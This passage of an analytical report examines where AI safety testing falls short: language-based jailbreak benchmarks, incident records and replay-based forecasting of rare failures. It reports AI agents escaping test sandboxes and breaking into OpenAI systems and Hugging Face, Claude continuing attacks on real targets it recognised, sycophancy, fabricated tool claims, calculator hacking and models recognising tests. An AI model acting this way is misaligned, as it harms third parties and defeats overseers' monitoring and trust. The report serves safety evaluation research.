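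Zhang and colleagues also found that answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese varied more from one attempt to the next. A benchmark that runs each question only once can easily miss occasional failures, so it is likely to be least reliable in the languages that already have the fewest questions.

### Studies in which English did better

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in 78 low-resource languages. On average, 21.9 to 44.4 percent of the requests that a model had handled safely in English drew unsafe answers in the other languages. Faulty translations may partly explain which languages looked worst.

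These rates can't settle the question of reversals, because Migone dropped every request that a model had already failed in English. By this measure, a model that fails at random on 20 percent of requests in every language would have a failure rate of 20 percent in Swahili and zero in English, although it is equally safe in both. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots* appears to present the same research, and the company has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells multilingual training data.

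Tests of models that can use tools give better evidence against a general reversal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measures how often models agree to fetch a web page for harmful and for harmless requests. The table gives averages for eight models.

| Language | Used the tool for harmful requests | Used the tool for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
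| English | 61.7% | 97.2% |
| Chinese | 68.1% | 96.0% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 96.2% |

The last column makes these results more convincing than a plain failure rate. The models handled harmless requests almost equally well in all three languages, so they understood Hindi well enough to act on it, but they were much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Hindi. The gap was wider in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, where tool use on harassment requests was on average 51 percentage points higher than in English. However, fetching a page isn't itself the harm, and a model might still refuse to help after reading it.

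### Tests written by local people

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation by using new tests written for ten pairs of countries and languages, with 450 harmful requests and 100 cultural scenarios for each pair. AI models drafted the material, and two native speakers per country chose what to keep. The requests include harms that a translator of English prompts would not encounter, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposits that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent.

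The table shows how often requests succeeded, averaged over ten leading models.

| Country and language | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| United States, English | 34.5% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 38.7% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 39.1% |
| India, Hindi | 42.2% |
| France, French | 43.6% |
| Germany, German | 43.9% |
| Japan, Japanese | 47.9% |
| Spain, Spanish | 48.3% |
| South Korea, Korean | 52.8% |
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 57.0% |

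The ten models were safest on average in American English, which was not the worst setting for any of them. Seven did worst in the Emirates setting. But the rest of the order doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language, or probably the amount of testing. Models did better in Indonesian and Turkish than in German, French and Spanish, which have far more of both. Choi and colleagues kept only requests that had already succeeded against other models, so the success rates are high and don't describe ordinary use.

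Locally written requests are more realistic but harder to compare across languages. The Korean requests may be more difficult than the Indonesian ones, and because each country is represented by only one language, nobody can separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country. The ten languages also exclude the lowest-resource languages, in which Zhang and colleagues found the most erratic answers.

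Grok's results were the opposite of those on MultiJail. Grok 4.20 gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the American requests and to between 21 and 48 percent of those from the other nine countries. It is a newer model than the Groks that Zhang and colleagues tested, so xAI may have fixed its English failures first, and those fixes only partly carried over to other languages. The requests were also completely different, which may be enough to explain the opposite results.

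Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and several looked safe because they gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. Of the seven with failure rates below 35 percent, four gave more such replies than proper refusals. The ten leading models hardly ever gave such replies, so it is more plausible that small local models have low failure rates because they don't understand the prompts than that large international ones do.

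Each cultural scenario contains an ordinary request with a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble in the country where it is set, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. Models pointed out the problem in 69.5 percent of American scenarios, 38.5 percent of Turkish ones and 37.7 percent of Indian ones. Counts of refusals miss these failures because nobody asked for anything harmful, but someone who takes the advice could still get into trouble. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for checking whether a model refuses but overlooking cases where it goes along with a user's dangerous assumption.

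### Does safety training carry over?

A lack of tests in Latvian would matter little if safety training in English protected every language equally. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether it does. They started with two versions of Meta's Llama model whose safeguards other people had disabled. They trained these models to prefer refusals over harmful answers, using examples in different sets of languages, and then tested the resulting models with 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the average rates of unsafe answers for the high-resource group (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and the lower-resource group (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

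| Training examples | Number | Large model, high-resource | Large model, lower-resource | Small model, high-resource | Small model, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
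| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

Most of the protection from English examples carried over to the lower-resource languages, where fewer than 3,000 of them cut the large model's failures from 69 to 9 percent. The remaining failure rate was uneven, at 20 percent in Slovenian and 2 percent in Polish. Examples in all 12 languages reduced the average to under 1 percent, but that training set was also 12 times as large, so some of the gain may have come from the extra data. In the small model, English examples alone worked better for the lower-resource languages than the full set did, which makes it hard to draw a simple rule from these results.

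The experiment probably makes carry-over look easier than it is, for two reasons. The original Llama models had safety training before someone disabled it, so the new examples may have revived old behaviour instead of teaching it afresh. Even Latvian also has far more text online than most African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines models' internal activity and finds that harmful prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the patterns associated with safety in English, though it acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. Problems can occur in well-resourced languages too. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that safety training doesn't always generalise between English and Italian, and that common remedies can have unpredictable effects.

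### How well does little testing predict low safety?

How little a language is tested only weakly predicts how unsafe models are in it. Models were safer in English, the most heavily tested language, on both the tool-use tests and the locally written tests, and the training experiment shows how a gap could arise. But safety varies far more by model than by language. On the locally written tests, models' average failure rates ranged from 2.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8 percent for Mistral Large 3, while country averages ranged only from 34.5 to 57.0 percent. A Korean speaker who wants a safe model would learn more from Claude's and Mistral's English scores than from knowing that Korean is rarely tested.

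These studies also can't show that a lack of testing caused the failures. Languages with few safety tests usually also have little ordinary text and few safety examples for training, and any of these three shortages could make a model less safe. Testing protects users only if the developer acts on the results. The older Groks failed more than one time in five in English, even though English has had more safety tests than any other language.

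For the same reason, the reversals show that an English score can't be assumed to be either the best or the worst case. A developer that tested only in English would have underestimated the risk in Swahili for some of OpenAI's models and overestimated it for Grok. If a model is least safe in its most used language, failures are concentrated where it has the most users. Extra tests in less used languages will then do little for the average user, although an attacker who can choose any language will still look for the one in which the model is least safe.

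Results from well-tested languages can help predict failures in other languages. Zhang and colleagues left out each of ten languages in turn and used results from the other nine to predict which answers in the omitted language would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, their statistical model ranked them correctly about 87 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a forecast based only on each AI model's overall failure rate. Most of the improvement probably comes from knowing which requests are hard to answer safely in general. The method can't identify requests that are hard only in the omitted language, so testers would still need speakers of that language to find them.

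A fairer test of neglect would compare languages with similar amounts of training text but very different amounts of traffic and testing. Burmese could be one language in such a pair. Developers could run this comparison now, because they know how many people write to their models in each language and how many safety tests they have run in it.

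## Have known failures come from rarely used settings?

Researchers who compare languages find failures by testing for them. Incident records cover failures that have already affected real people or computer systems, so they can include harm in settings nobody thought to test.

Documented failures have come from both heavily used and rarely used settings. One of the best-known occurred in ChatGPT, and most of the offenders OpenAI has caught also used ChatGPT. But the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, in settings with no public users.

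### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This failure occurred in a widely used setting, since about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

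OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that came before the release. The company ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and experienced staff chatted with it. Safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users, but also subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of ChatGPT users then tried the new version. Results on the fixed questions generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some staff testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

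None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial couldn't fill that gap, because people often like being agreed with. A larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. Training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

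This case counts against a simple link between low traffic and failure, since OpenAI had tested the product but not for sycophancy. It fits the theory better if personal advice is treated as a separate context. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus, so testing could be said to have lagged behind a small but growing use. But the update affected ChatGPT's manner generally, so a test for sycophancy in ordinary conversations would probably have caught the problem.

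Evaluations may also have missed problems in long conversations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces part of the company's first statement, in which OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A test that grades single replies can't detect a user becoming more convinced of a false belief over several weeks. But the statement gives no figures for long and short conversations, so it doesn't show that the failure was worse in long ones.

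OpenAI noticed the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

### What caught offenders used

OpenAI also publishes reports on people who deliberately misuse its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Their activities included scams, hacking and covert influence operations. OpenAI thought the offenders were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new abilities from its models.

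Many known cases of misuse involved ordinary ChatGPT accounts and common tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group linked to the Russian network Rybar that used ChatGPT to translate and write social media posts. The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) wrote posts for invented Americans and Chinese immigrants, and also had ChatGPT remove links from text and format lists of usernames. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would reveal little about this misuse, because most of these requests would be harmless if someone else had made them.

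Some offenders also used less visible routes. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reports that the February 2026 cases involved both ChatGPT and the developer interface. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that offenders may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. In an earlier case, OpenAI found a probable Russian operation using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

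These reports are good evidence that offenders use mainstream products, but not that they prefer them. OpenAI can investigate only its own services, so its list would be mostly ChatGPT users even if most AI-assisted crime took place elsewhere.

### Failures before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system. A research model that OpenAI had not intended to release was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data to a public page.

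The failure was concentrated in an unusual part of the test, the tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. If the other 7 percent came from the same test, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. The agents responsible had also used very large amounts of reasoning. A tester who gave the same model easier tasks, or stopped it sooner, might have missed the failure.

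OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but it was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and their main training runs. One reason not to monitor everything is the extra computing required. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The gap was therefore in work that OpenAI had judged less risky, which is not the same as work with little traffic.

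OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because investigators had improved a monitor using what they learned from the incident. Research has also shown that a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to its goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). One OpenAI team had already noticed a warning sign, unauthorised internet access, in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

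Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Four of these runs affected the same organisation and exposed several hundred rows of its data. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

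Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, so someone who reviewed 10,000 of those runs at random would have had a 64 percent chance of finding none of the six. The figure is unusually precise for an AI incident, but it can't be applied to ordinary use because the runs were hacking exercises in which Anthropic had instructed Claude to break into something. Anthropic later found that the count was also incomplete, because its search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident from January 2026.

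Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

OpenAI had another failure after it expanded its monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the live internet and used a public chatbot service, although it was meant to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company's safety case, its argument for why the work was safe, had assumed the model couldn't do this. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).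 This setting was closely watched by September, so a lack of attention is a less convincing explanation than it was in July.

### Does public release still matter?

Companies have traditionally organised safeguards around release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area needed sufficient safeguards before release. Only a model at the "Critical" level also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

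Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks this approach is out of date. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, in a post that Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes. Hobbhahn's argument is that a capable model with bad goals will already cause harm in training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to take place during training. (Apollo sells evaluations, so it could benefit from that change.)

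The 2026 incidents support part of this argument. Hugging Face was never a customer of the research model that broke into its systems, and a policy that applied only at release would not have protected the company. The number of users is a poor measure of risk for such a model, because a few agents with enough time and computing power can do serious damage.

But Hobbhahn's claim is too broad if it covers every kind of harm. Sycophancy became a problem for ChatGPT users only when OpenAI released the update, and scammers need a model they can access. The two developers also disagree about how far bad goals were involved. OpenAI describes its incident as misaligned behaviour, while Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures because Claude had false information about where it was. Anthropic's explanation is convincing for the early stages of each attack, but less so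 for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway.

### One model, different safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both ran these tests without the safeguards that customers normally get. Developers do this to find out what a model can do when nothing restrains it. The results can therefore differ greatly from those in a finished product.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during hacking tasks. Using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If the model did this in 1 percent of runs without those safeguards and 0.01 percent with them, a thousand runs of the unprotected model would produce about ten failures, while the same number of protected runs would have a 90 percent chance of producing none. Finding no failures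 in the popular product would therefore provide almost no information about how the same model behaves without those safeguards.

The same issue affects products that other companies build. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media, news organisations and other businesses that did not develop the models. Those businesses may add their own instructions and filters. Axios also reports that outside testers often share a single API connection with a usage limit. Their findings may apply better to a bare model than to ChatGPT or a bank's chatbot.

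A dispute over voting information shows how hard it is to tell whether the interface matters. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the November 2026 US elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the October results. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

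*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's high error rate. Checking this would require error counts for the same questions, asked on the same days through both the interface and the website. But Anthropic's response implies that voters who use another company's election tool, built on the same interface, could have less protection than people who use Claude's own website.

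Similar arguments took place in 2024. Workshop participants rated more than half of five models' answers to voting questions as inaccurate (Fortune, 2024). Meta dismissed the results because the test had used developer interfaces and so didn't match what people see in a chatbot. Proof News later put some of the questions to consumer chatbots (*Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*). ChatGPT gave an official website when asked where to vote in one Philadelphia ZIP code, while the developer version had earlier recommended an unofficial one. The two tests were months apart, so OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

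Some voting questions are also rarely asked. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal ballot rules and polling places can vary by state, county and precinct. Many people may ask how to register, but few ask about the deadline in one district. One of Claude's errors was to give registration dates for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Yet the nonprofit found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, which is evidence against obscure questions being the main cause.

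*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research group ISD, found faults in 29 percent of answers to general questions in English, and 12 percent of answers could have seriously misled someone. ISD chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical state. The rates also can't show whether common questions get better answers than rare ones.

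### Why incident counts don't give failure rates

The table sorts the main cases by how many people used the setting and how the failure became known.

| Failure | Use of the setting | Gap in testing or monitoring | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | 500 million people a week | No release test for sycophancy | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring, within days |
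| Scams and influence operations, 2025–2026 | Mostly ChatGPT accounts | Many requests looked ordinary | OpenAI's investigations |
| Wrong voting answers, October 2026 | Seven popular AI services | Not public | A nonprofit's test |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No public users | No monitoring of written reasoning | Hugging Face's disclosure, then an alert at OpenAI |
| Claude's access to real organisations, from January 2026 | No public users | Live internet connections that testers hadn't noticed | Anthropic's review of old transcripts |

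Five cases can't establish where failures are most common, and the last column suggests that the record is biased toward failures that many people can see. Hundreds of millions of people could notice that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. By contrast, Anthropic's January incident went undetected until August, and the company started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

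Like users' error reports, recorded incidents depend on traffic and the share of failures that people notice and report, as well as on the failure rate. Suppose a busy setting has 100 million conversations and 100 recorded incidents, while a quiet one has 100,000 conversations and one incident. The quiet setting accounts for only about 1 percent of the incidents, but its recorded rate is ten times as high. If people report 1 percent of failures in the busy setting and 0.1 percent in the quiet one, the true failure rates would be about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a hundredfold difference. Even that comparison would be uncertain, because a single recorded incident is compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6.

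Public records rarely show how much traffic a setting gets or what share of its failures are reported. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined this problem in three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Others pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is confidential. Public databases of AI incidents also use different criteria, so their totals can't simply be added together.

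Relying on news reports doesn't always favour busy settings. A break-in by AI agents is dramatic enough to make headlines even if the model has no users. The failures most likely to go unrecorded are undramatic ones in small products, such as a clinic's chatbot giving patients the wrong preparation instructions. Rao and colleagues also cite work on harms that are spread across thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Mild sycophancy could be such a harm and could go unnoticed even in a product as popular as ChatGPT.

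Developers often can't see how their models are used in other companies' products. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that a developer learns about this use only if the customer monitors it and shares the results, or if the developer can observe it another way. Privacy promises to business customers can prevent such sharing. Employees may also use AI through personal accounts without their employers' knowledge. Users could fill some of these gaps by reporting problems, but they may not know how or may find it too much trouble. Workshop participants expected mainly unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys.

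Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. For AI incidents, the easy data comes from large consumer products and from companies that choose to publish investigations. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how many failures go unreported, so their work can't be used to correct the counts.

Few people see internal tests happen, but the tests can leave complete records. Such records let Anthropic count six runs out of 141,006, some of them months after they had happened. To do the same for a hospital's chatbot, someone would need the hospital's conversation logs, permission to read them and a reliable way to recognise a harmful answer.

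## What can real conversations reveal about rare failures?

AI developers have the logs of their own chatbots, and OpenAI has used its logs to forecast how often an unreleased model will fail. Its method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations using the new model and counts the bad answers. It can measure failures that occur at least once in a few hundred thousand answers. For rarer failures, researchers either make a model fail more often and correct for that afterwards, or extrapolate from the requests it handles worst.

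### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has tracked before.
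4. Write fixed instructions for an AI grader for each kind of failure. The share of new answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The new model writes only one answer per replay, and all the earlier answers come from the old model. A replay therefore can't show how someone might change over weeks of talking to the new model, which was one of OpenAI's concerns after GPT-4o became sycophantic. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts, but their graders judged only the last answer in each conversation.

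The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. More than half were real conversations with GPT-5.4, which the researchers used to check their forecasts. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

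The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface and Codex. It also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all conversations from users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A conversation in which someone uploads a contract or a medical scan to ordinary ChatGPT is therefore missing from the data.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

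Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test reported in OpenAI's system cards that uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For failures whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between successive models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 percent) for Challenging Prompts. These cases come from three releases and cover only harmful content, because Challenging Prompts has no equivalent for most of the other categories. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

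Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. Its prompts drew no extremist answers from any model, so it forecast no change each time, while the real rate changed at least 2.5-fold at every release. Without extremism, random replays score 9 of 10 on large changes and Challenging Prompts scores 7 of 10, a much less impressive difference. But the extremism misses are relevant to rare failures, because random replays picked up changes in a failure that a fixed set of difficult prompts didn't detect at all.

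The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
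| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers' first hypothesis was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each failure stays as common as it was in the previous model. The results didn't support it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, mostly because big losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed a big gain on false claims about tools. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which a developer can't be sure of before release.

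Simulation can detect a failure and still badly misjudge how common it will be. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was about a twentieth of the real one (a 21-fold error), while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by only 3.2-fold. Yet calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can discover new failures. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated search found it.

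OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 answers would typically correspond to a real rate of about 7 or 15. To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. Any gap between those results and the real rates had to come from chance or the replay software. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers say they have since fixed one likely cause.

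The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also less blind than OpenAI had planned. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March, before release, but then improved their software and registered new ones on 20 April, before looking at the real outcomes. After looking, they corrected two mistakes, both favouring the simulation. In the corrected results, the simulation's rates beat those derived from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation.

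An accurate overall failure rate can still hide a problem in a rare context. The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exactly right, but it doesn't show whether the failures were spread across all users or concentrated in one language. At 15.9 failures per 100,000, roughly 200,000 replays contain about 32 failures, too few to compare hundreds of contexts.

### Do models recognise replays as tests?

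A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replays as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from six groups of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file often revealed that a conversation was a conventional test.

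They also searched the models' written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. It appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.08 percent of replays, but in 62 percent of one set of scheming tests and 76 percent of one set of cheating tests. This is strong evidence that replays look more natural to models than conventional tests do, but a model might recognise a replay without writing anything about it. Testers lose this advantage when they have to invent prompts for a context that is missing from the logs.

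### Replaying the work of coding agents

In a separate experiment on Codex, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions between OpenAI staff and GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because agents run commands, edit files and contact other systems. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

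The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. A judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing.

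The experiment shows that realistic replays of coding work are possible, but it doesn't fill the gap in the main study. OpenAI's staff are unusual users, and the sample included only sessions for which the company had a complete copy of the code. A bank that uses Codex on 30-year-old software may see quite different failures. Neither experiment used traffic from the developer interface that other companies' products use.

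### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to have their chats published. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

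In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though nobody could have seen that failure in 2023. But its errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected to agents as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were just a single greeting. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid sensitive subjects, so WildChat is probably weakest on the private and unusual uses that are hardest for outsiders to study any other way.

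Researchers can at least use a public collection to test different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models from four companies, and had an OpenAI model judge them. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios, and they ranked almost the same on both tests. WildChat may measure a general quality that carries over to dangerous situations, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, neither ranking is a good guide to rare and severe failures.

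### How many conversations does it take?

Sampling conversations in proportion to traffic requires very large samples to find rare failures. The table shows the chance that a failure appears at least once in samples of different sizes, assuming conversations are independent.

| Conversations sampled | Failure once in 100,000 | Failure once in 1 million | Failure once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
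| 200,000 | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3 million | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

By the rule of three, a sample needs about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI estimates that its experiments couldn't measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. If ChatGPT gave 2.5 billion answers a day, a failure in one answer out of 10 million would still happen 250 times a day.

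Measuring a failure's rate also takes far more conversations than seeing it once. The standard error of an estimate based on k failures is about 1/√k of the estimate, so getting it down to 10 percent takes about 100 failures. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that means a billion conversations. The grader must be extremely accurate as well. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 100,000, false alarms would outnumber real failures by about 100 to 1.

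The simulation can miss failures in rare contexts even when the failure rate there is high. Suppose one conversation in 20,000 concerns a certain task, which is about the average for the rarest tasks on Claude.ai, and the model fails in 1 percent of them. That is one failure per 2 million conversations overall. A sample of 1 million would contain about 50 conversations on the task and have only a 39 percent chance of including a failure. The simulation would therefore probably miss the problem, though few people would accept a 1 percent failure rate in, say, advice on drug doses.

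### Rare requests and rare answers

Deployment simulation samples one answer to each of many requests, so it counts failures caused by rare requests together with rare bad answers to ordinary requests, such as the coding model's occasional unsafe comparison of secret tokens.

How a model's failures are spread across requests affects what a tester gains by repeating the same request. Two models might each fail once in a million answers on average. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any request, while Model B always fails on one request in a million and never on the others. Testing a million requests once each would have a 63 percent chance of catching a failure in either model. Testing 1,000 requests 1,000 times each would still have a 63 percent chance of catching a failure in A, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching one in B.

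### Making rare answers more common

Importance sampling is a way to estimate rare events without waiting for them to occur at their natural rate. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure less weight to make up for it. For k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the real model gives that answer and q is the probability that the altered version does. The term h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

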